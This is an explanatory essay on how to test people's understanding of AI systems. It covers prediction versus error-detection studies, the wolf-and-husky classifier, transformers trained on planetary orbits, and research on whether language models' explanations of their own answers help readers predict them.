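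A simulated AI looked at photographs of 24 meals, judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each, and was right on 18. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. When the AI was wrong, the explanation usually gave a clue to the mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

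In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this AI after predicting it | 62% | 38% |
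| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after making decisions | 37% | 63% |

Prediction scores did not favor either explanation, though people making predictions preferred the similar plates. People making real decisions preferred the list of ingredients, but they overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates. A designer who relied on prediction scores would have missed that difference, and asking the people making real decisions which explanation they preferred would have led the designer to choose the one that helped them less in overruling mistakes.

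Buçinca and colleagues explain the results by mental effort. People found the ingredient lists harder to think through. They had to do so when predicting, and disliked it, but when deciding they could skip the list and accept the recommendation. A follow-up in which 11 people thought aloud while making decisions gives this account some support. Thinking aloud makes people attend to the explanation, and eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. But people in this small group agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates, the opposite of the main result.

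The average participant also scored 11 points lower than a simple rule would have. Participants knew the true answer, and the AI was right three times in four, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored 75 percent.

The decision scores have a similar benchmark. Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p, that its user corrects a share d of its mistakes, and that the user wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. The user's accuracy is then

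p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d,

which is better than accepting every answer only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf. With similar plates, d was 0.63 and f was 0.22, so people gained about 16 points by correcting mistakes and lost about 16.5 by rejecting good advice. They ended up very slightly worse off than if they had agreed with everything. A test that counts only the mistakes people catch would therefore overstate how well they can supervise a system, and would give full marks to someone who disagreed with it every time.

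### Learning where a translator fails

A user can know where a system tends to fail without being able to predict its outputs. Most people can't predict exactly how a program will translate a spoken French sentence, but they may learn which translations to distrust. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind of knowledge in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*.

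Forty-five people received 16 short passages of French speech with English translations by Whisper, a widely used speech translation system. A separate language model had to answer a question about each passage from the English text alone. Participants could accept each translated sentence or pay for a professional translation. In 11 passages, Whisper had made an error that would cause a wrong answer.

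A participant earned 12 points for a correct final answer, minus an equal share for each sentence sent to the professional, and lost six points for a wrong answer. Replacing one sentence out of four cut the reward to nine, and replacing all four cut it to zero. This scoring penalizes both false alarms and missed errors. Someone who accepted every translation would finish with 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and someone who replaced every sentence would get all the answers right and finish with zero. If every passage had four sentences and each faulty one had one bad sentence, a perfect player would earn 11 × 9 + 5 × 12 = 159 points. The participants averaged 45.

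They generally improved with practice. They learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural English and from speech that was noisy or easy to mishear. They had the most trouble learning from a passage's topic, although Whisper did worse on sports than on science. A fault visible in a single sentence is presumably easier to learn from than a pattern that appears only across many passages.

Some participants saw the likely errors highlighted. They answered correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people without help, but earned fewer points (39 against 47) because they tended to replace whatever the program had marked. Others saw a written transcript of the French and averaged 50 points. Each of these groups had only 15 people, so the ranking is tentative.

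Knowledge of French seemed to matter too. Fluent speakers averaged 57 points and people with basic French averaged 39, and the basic group became no better at choosing which sentences to replace. But Han and colleagues had sorted people into these groups partly by how well they rated other translations from the same system. The fluent group therefore included people who had already shown they could recognize a bad translation, so the link between French and error detection may be weaker than it looks.

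### What failing to notice an error shows

People who rely on an AI usually see its output before they act, so they gain little from being able to predict it. They have to decide whether to accept it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this argument about language models and distinguishes explanations that help people predict a model from those that help them judge whether an answer is correct. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) likewise lists predicting a model and detecting its errors as separate tests. On this view, the people who saw the short formula and accepted the model's price of $1.5 million for a cramped one-bedroom apartment lacked the knowledge users need most, however well they could predict its prices.

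Participants could already see much of that knowledge, though. The formula shows that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and gives no weight to the number of bedrooms, and the researchers used it to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Participants also needed a sense of what such an apartment is worth. The model's error is its price minus the apartment's true value, so once people see the model's price, any mistake they make about the size of the error comes from their estimate of the true value. A person could know the formula by heart and still miss the error because they don't know the property market. Similarly, a loan officer who had learned her system's true rule would need to know something about borrowers to recognize a bad loan.

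People may know little about the subject they are judging. In the meal experiment, those without an AI judged the fat content correctly 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who know a problem well can check a language model's answer without any explanation. People who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a brief explanation of where the answer came from. People who had no idea how to solve it accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer.

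So a failure to notice errors can come from ignorance of the subject, inattention or a false belief about the AI. People may also correct a mistake without understanding why the model made it, as the published apartment study acknowledges. Anyone who looks carefully can see that churros are not sweet potato fries, and on a yes-or-no question that is enough to reject the AI's answer with hardly any idea of how the AI works. This may be how people who saw similar plates got 63 percent right when the AI was wrong, well above what others managed unaided.

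A tester can separate these causes by telling people the correct answer and asking where the system will go wrong. For instance, they could say that a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment sold for $649,000 and ask whether the model's price was higher or lower. Someone who understood the formula could answer without knowing anything about New York property. The prediction task about meals came close to this, since participants knew the true fat content, and they foresaw only about 40 percent of the AI's mistakes. That suggests they understood the AI poorly or tended to assume it was right, although predicting its answer from a list of foods also requires some knowledge of which foods are fatty.

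Seeing the short formula made people better at predicting the model but worse at assessing its output in an unusual case, even though Speith and colleagues rank assessing an output as less demanding than predicting one.

### When to test for error detection

An error-detection test should accompany a prediction test whenever someone will use the result to decide whether people can safely rely on a system or supervise it. Such people include doctors who use diagnostic software and loan officers who can overrule a system's decision. Error detection matters less for an applicant who only wants to know what the bank will decide. A feed that ranks posts by the number of likes may have no errors to detect, because its ranking is correct by definition.

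The tester has to choose the errors deliberately. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a random test of 20 cases has an 18 percent chance of including any mistakes. But a test full of mistakes makes people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the tester should also include many correct outputs and record how often people reject them. A comparison group without the AI would show how much people know about the subject. Asking participants why they rejected an output would help distinguish those who understood the mistake from those who just disliked the answer.

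The test should also resemble ordinary use. People treated the model's advice differently when they estimated the price first or read a warning, and perhaps when they thought aloud. It may be good to build these steps into the system itself, but if they are added only to the test, people will be more alert during the test than on the job.

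## Accurate predictions that fail on unfamiliar cases: wolves and orbits

An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms exposed a flaw in the pricing model that had not shown up with ordinary apartments. Unusual photographs expose a similar flaw in a well-known image classifier, which seems to tell wolves from huskies but relies on whether there is snow in the picture.

### Snow in the background

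In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, pose or position.

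The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow to identify wolves. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky, and had labeled the other eight correctly. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that led to the classifier's answer, and answered the same questions again.

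| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. It also measured trust and suspicion without asking students to predict the classifier's output for new photographs. A student who suspected snow could still have got some of those predictions wrong. For a husky on pale sand, that student would probably have predicted "husky", but the classifier also responds to light backgrounds and would probably have output "wolf".

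Suppose an observer believes that the classifier recognizes animals. She can tell wolves from huskies herself, so she predicts that it will answer "wolf" for every wolf. A tester shows her 100 ordinary photographs, in which most animals have their usual background, and then 100 in which the tester has made every combination of animal and background equally common.

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Observer's prediction | Ordinary set | Separated set |
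|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Wolf | 45 | 25 |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf | 5 | 25 |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | Husky | 5 | 25 |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky | 45 | 25 |

She scores 90 percent on the ordinary photographs and 50 percent, the same as guessing, on the others. If the tester showed her only wolves on grass and huskies on snow, she would get every one wrong.

Unfamiliar photographs would not necessarily expose her mistake. Even if they showed wolves of other colors in other poses, she would still score 90 percent as long as nine animals in ten appeared against their usual background. The test has to vary the animal and its background independently, as with likes and retweets in the feed experiment.

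Someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow would correctly predict all 200 of its answers, including the 60 wrong ones. Testing whether the classifier classifies new photographs correctly is therefore different from testing whether a person can predict its answers on them.

### Predicting biased and unbiased classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did ask people to predict a model's output. Their title makes prediction necessary for understanding, but they also treat it as sufficient, saying that people understand a model's rules if they can predict its output from the rules they have inferred.

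They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one of three classifiers. The first classified wolves and huskies and had the same bias toward the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that look alike to non-experts. The third was a standard image-recognition network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. The researchers balanced the wolf and fox images, as Hase and Bansal had done, so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

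These were the average scores in the last round:

| Classifier | No explanation | Best of six kinds of heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.6% |

Picking the best of six makes the heatmaps look somewhat more helpful than they were. Over all three rounds, three kinds of heatmap reliably helped with the wolves and three with the leaves, but only one kind helped with both. None reliably helped with the foxes.

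Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses but not which features of that part it responds to. A person can see the snow when a heatmap marks the ground beneath a wolf, but when it marks a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the ears' shape, size or color matters. Consistent with this explanation, the heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the three tasks differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

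The explanations thus worked best for the classifier with a crude and visible bias. People who can predict that classifier after seeing a heatmap may still find an ordinary one hard to predict, even with a heatmap. The test images were also of the same kind as the ones people had studied, although they were new. A score of 84 percent shows that participants had learned to use something about the background, but it doesn't show whether they would have predicted correctly for an image with pale sand in the background.

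### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can learn more about a predictor when it is a neural network, because they can retrain it and examine its internals. In the next example, a network rather than a person makes the predictions, which are about the orbits of planets instead of an AI's outputs.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had to predict the next positions of a sun and its planets from their past positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

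Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately in the 17th century, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that both men's models worked about equally well on orbits, but that Newton's ideas also applied to new tasks. The researchers therefore gave their network a new task, to predict forces.

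They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a small amount of new data. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance.

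For comparison, they gave a much simpler learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. The comparison favors the simpler method, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Gravity pulls twice as hard on a planet that is twice as heavy, but that planet is also twice as hard to move. The transformer therefore had little chance of inferring the mass, which the simpler method received as an input.

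Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses stay constant along an orbit, one known force and distance are enough to calculate the force at any other distance. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The formula that best fit its predictions was m₁ divided by eʳ, which is also wrong, so the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

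### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one possible new task, and the network might happen to be bad at it. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses many tasks, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way and not another. For the orbits, the probe worked like this:

1. The researchers chose the facts that a Newtonian would use, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the system's state.
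2. They invented 100 small tasks. Each had 100 examples that paired part of an orbit with a number, calculated as a weighted sum of the facts in the state. The weights differed from task to task.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. They recorded the outputs of all 100 copies on the same 2,000 new inputs.
5. They compared pairs of inputs. When two inputs had similar states, the copies should have given them similar outputs, and when the states differed, so should the outputs. A simple model that received the true state showed how strong this pattern ought to be.

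The network did poorly. Its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The probe checks whether the network treats inputs as alike when they are alike under the proposed theory. It does not require a single right answer for each new input, since 100 examples may be consistent with several answers.

This is easier to see in another of their examples, which MIT's article describes as a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. After "right, right, left" it is on the second pad, and after "right, stay, stay" it is there too. Each task assigns every pad a 0 or a 1 at random. A network that kept track of the frog would always give these two sequences the same answer. Vafa and colleagues calculated two scores from

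P(same answer | same pad) and P(different answers | different pads),

rescaled so that 0 means the answers carry no information about the pad and 1 is perfect. With five pads, a transformer whose most likely next call was always a legal one scored only 0.48 and 0.68.

The researchers also studied networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks' top choice was nearly always legal, but instead of tracking the full board, they tended to treat two different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct, and that list is enough to predict a legal move.

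Networks that did poorly on the probe could still be useful for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello transformer to identify which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6 percent of the time if it had first been trained to predict moves, and 75.4 percent if it had not, so it had evidently learned a good deal about boards from that earlier training.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

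Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that the orbit network did not learn about forces because of the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random. At first, the codes for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate.

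Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the positions during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions each network could use. Newton's theory needs only two. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) = 2r(now) − r(before) − GM × r(now) / |r(now)|³ × Δt²,

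where r is the planet's position relative to its star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star.

The researchers could read the force almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network restricted to two positions, with an R² of about 0.999. In a network that could use 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force but about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse. That network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Because this method was less sensitive to noise, the second network predicted orbits more accurately than the first, so a tester who chose between them by their predictions would have picked the one without Newton's mechanism.

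Kepler's method is better than a typical surface heuristic because a lone planet orbiting a star does follow an ellipse. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a system, built on Kepler's assumptions, that learned the shape of Mars's orbit. It estimated the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The paper credits the system with genuine but limited understanding, though it notes that the assumptions may already contain some of Kepler's insight.

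Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people can predict the path of a thrown ball without Newton's equations. He suggests that more varied tasks would distinguish Kepler's model from Newton's, since Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, where ellipses are no help.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would also cope better with situations unlike its training data, but their own network might not. All the stars in their simulations have the same mass, and the two positions given to the network show where a planet is and how fast it is moving but not how heavy its star is. If the star were twice as heavy, the network would presumably still apply the pull of the original star, which would be half the true pull. A network given 100 positions could in principle detect the heavier star from the planet's earlier motion.

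### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning Vafa and colleagues used changes the network so much that a tester may no longer be measuring what the network had learned before.

To show this, they repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of getting forces out of the network. First, they left the network unchanged and fitted a simple linear formula to its internal activity. On orbits outside the range of the training data, the resulting forces correlated with the true forces at 0.91. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of each planet's speed and distance from the sun. The researchers blame the narrow data, in which the sun always had the same mass.

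They also found the opposite error when they tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. A linear formula could recover hardly anything about the explosion's energy from the unchanged networks. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71. A tester would have credited the networks with knowledge they gained only during the test.

This is a serious objection to treating failure after fine-tuning as proof that a network contains no information about forces. It weakens the probe's own claim less, because that claim concerns how a network learns new tasks. If the network contained information about force but fine-tuning discarded it, the network tended not to use that information when learning the new task. The complaint about narrow data also applies more to the test on our own solar system than to the test on 9,000 systems, whose suns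 varied in mass. A correlation of 0.91 means that the linear formula accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in force, so the unchanged network contained at best a useful approximation to Newton's law.

### Interpreting a transfer test

A person or a network can have the right rule and still fail a transfer test, for example because the new task is confusing. In a small additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models could presumably all have stated Newton's law and so passed an explanation test. But the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models may not have recognized the problem.

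One safeguard is to give the same test to a predictor that is known to have the right information, as Vafa and colleagues did. With people, a tester could tell some participants the true rule before the test. If those participants also do badly, the new task is too hard or confusing to show what the others believe.

Passing a transfer test is also limited evidence, because each test changes only certain things. A person who has learned about snow will pass a test that moves huskies onto snow but may fail one that moves them onto sand. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested networks separately on forecasting orbits, on learning forces from a few examples, and on applying what they had learned to orbits of a different shape or around a heavier star. They found that better estimates of a physical quantity did not necessarily make long-range forecasts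 more reliable. A tester should therefore choose changes that the person is likely to meet, such as a new branch for the loan officer, and claim success only for those kinds of change.

### From networks to people

The orbit experiments' method of asking many small new questions can also be used to test people, though the experiments do not show that people who predict well rely on shortcuts. Instead of using one dramatic example, a tester could tell people a model's prices for a few apartments and ask which other apartments it would price similarly.

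The method can't be fully copied with people, because they remember earlier tasks and learn from them, whereas Vafa and colleagues could start every task with a fresh copy of the network. The questions can also give the answer away, since a person who sees five huskies on snow in a row will start to wonder whether the snow matters. But a short test is unlikely to erase what a person already knows about a system, so the main objection to fine-tuning mostly doesn't apply to people. If a person does badly, tiredness or misread instructions are more plausible explanations than lost knowledge.

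People can also say when a case is unlike anything they have seen, so a transfer test can allow "can't tell" as an answer. Someone who knows the classifier relies on snow but answers "can't tell" for a husky on pale sand has noticed where her rule stops being reliable. A test that forced her to choose would record only a right or wrong guess.

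## Explanations that help people predict a language model

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A reader sees one answer with its explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions, or responds "can't tell". If the inferences are usually right, the explanation seems to contain something true about the model. But it could pass this test and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the answer.

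### Bacon in Casablanca

One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes if asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but when the researchers asked, it answered no. The facts in the explanation were correct, but the explanation gave readers a false belief about the model.

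The researchers had language models write ten such follow-up questions for each explanation. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could fill gaps with ordinary knowledge, for instance that pepperoni usually contains pork, but had to follow the explanation wherever it applied. The researchers set aside questions that the explanation did not settle and calculated two measures from the rest:

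precision = correct inferences / questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose the follow-up questions about Casablanca are whether it is hard to find pork belly, difficult to find a pepperoni pizza, and easy to find a café. The explanation does not imply an answer to the café question, so that question is excluded. If GPT-4 answers yes about the pizza and no about the pork belly, precision is 1/2. One of the researchers' three similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of different words in the pair, leaving out words like "is" and "to". The two remaining questions share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight words, so their similarity is 0.25 and generality, which is one minus similarity, is 0.75. An explanation scores higher on generality if it implies answers to questions on many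 different subjects.

Precision on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made little difference. Precision was 91.5 percent when people explained their own answers, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-4 on the same questions. As a check, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

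Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive. However, they could have missed a modest correlation because they compared only four explanations of each question and judged each by at most ten follow-ups. The noise from such small samples would push any correlation toward zero.

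Precision also doesn't account for how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation. The GPT models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew a lot of trivia might have predicted many of their answers unaided.

### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so to test explanations of longer outputs, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used a language model to split each explanation into separate points. For example, one point might be that a news summary should mention the key event, and another that it should include relevant quotes. For a new article that contained all of these elements, they measured precision as the share of the points that the explained model's summary covered.

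They did the same with medical advice. In one example, the model's explanation linked a runny nose lasting more than three months to chronic sinusitis, and listed three recommendations: endoscopy or imaging, a bacterial culture, and a saline nasal wash. When another patient described the same symptoms, the model suggested saline but neither kind of test. Only one of the three recommendations matched, so precision was 1/3.

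Human annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had an average precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The summary explanations were also about twice as general. Three other models showed the same contrast when GPT-4 Turbo was the annotator. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, like summarizing, better than they explain answers that draw on stored knowledge. Medical advice can also change with one detail. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up longer, but tell them to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention that they have started one.

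Part of the contrast may come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo split 96 percent of the summary explanations correctly but only 57 percent of the medical ones. The test was also easier for the summaries, because almost any summary of a news story mentions the key event, and readers would expect that without an explanation. The annotators checked whether the model's outputs were consistent with its explanation and made no predictions themselves, so the results show what a reader who trusted the explanation would have got right.

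### How much an explanation adds

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured prediction with and without the explanation. They tested 18 language models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model reads a description of a person and predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The two people in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

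The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five language models served as predictors, four of which were also among the 18 under test. Each predictor saw both cases and the answer to the first, and guessed how the tested model would answer the second. It then guessed again with the explanation in view. The researchers averaged the predictors' accuracy and calculated

normalized simulatability gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without)),

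where A(with) and A(without) are accuracy with and without the explanation. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A rise from 60 to 70 percent therefore counts the same as a rise from 90 to 92.5 percent, since each removes a quarter of the errors. A negative gain means that the explanations made predictions worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gain was

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) ≈ 0.347,

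so its explanations removed about 35 percent of the predictors' errors. In the full results below, sizes such as 4B are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
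| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
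| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The smallest models' explanations helped least, but above a modest size there was no clear trend, and the largest gain came from a Gemma model small enough to run on a laptop. The subject mattered more than the model's size. The average gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

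In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, rather than swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. For the ten models whose figures they highlight, this happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases. The term is a little too strong, because the predictors might have got some of those cases wrong without the explanation too. Some errors may also occur because a model can give different answers to the same question, which isn't a fault in the explanation. Even with this variation, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have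 achieved a gain of 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, far more than the explanations provided.

### Does a predictive explanation have to be true?

The metric is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Using it to test faithfulness means inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps an observer make those predictions. This inference is not logically valid, and neither is Hase and Bansal's inference from prediction to understanding.

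Correct predictions can still be good evidence of understanding. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 gave most weight to her tenure of less than three years, and Sonnet to her low pay for someone of her age and education. The second employee in the pair had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no and Sonnet did not, as expected from their explanations. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they read that model's explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's. The simplest account is that each model had named something that really affected its answer.

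Some explanations, like LIME's, help people predict a model's output by giving it away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In one example, a model had to choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. Its explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Anyone can tell from that sentence that the model chose exhaustion, whatever its real reason was.

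To correct for this, they first gave a predictor the explanation without the question. If it could still predict the model's answer, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then measured how much the explanations improved prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and averaged the two figures. Suppose that 90 explanations in 100 leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall improvement is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10.

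The adjustment can change the score greatly. In one experiment, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With one kind of explanation, the predictor matched the model's output 99.97 percent of the time, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85 percent of the time on one task and 97 percent on another. But crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations correlated more strongly with leakage than with the adjusted score, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how good they seem.

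Mayne and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, largely avoided leakage by asking about a different case from the one explained. Their predictors saw the original answer whether or not they got an explanation, so an explanation that merely repeated it added nothing. An explanation could still improve predictions by making the predictors more inclined to expect the same answer again. Without explanations, they expected too much change. When a tested model had given the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 percent with explanations. A persuasive argument for the first answer might have this effect even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided.

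The researchers tested a version of this objection by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain averaged 30 to 36 percent with a model's own explanations, depending on the family, and 28 to 33 percent with the replacements. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders can't learn from their answers.

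This comparison also weakens the case for faithfulness. The borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. The borrowed explanations may often have been true, since models trained on similar text probably give weight to similar things, but they may also have helped by supplying sensible reasons for the answer. The remaining tenth doesn't necessarily come from models observing their own reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a summary on the forum LessWrong that models may simply have learned facts about their own behavior during training.

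An explanation may also describe a pattern in the outputs instead of their cause. Suppose the loan officer's system produced an explanation that it approves people who earn more than $40,000. A reader who believed this would correctly predict 92 percent of its decisions on ordinary applicants, even though income played no part in them. If she would have got 60 percent right without the explanation, the gain would be (0.92 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.80, more than double that of any model in the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds would produce no gain, because a reader who can add would predict its correct sums equally well without the account.

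Pairs of applicants who differed only in income would show that the loan system's explanation is false. Some of Mayne and colleagues' pairs differ in a single feature like this, but others differ in two. The researchers also took both cases in each pair from the datasets, partly to avoid unrealistic people such as executives on very low salaries. The test cases therefore resemble those users will meet, but they also preserve some of the correlations that let a false explanation predict well.

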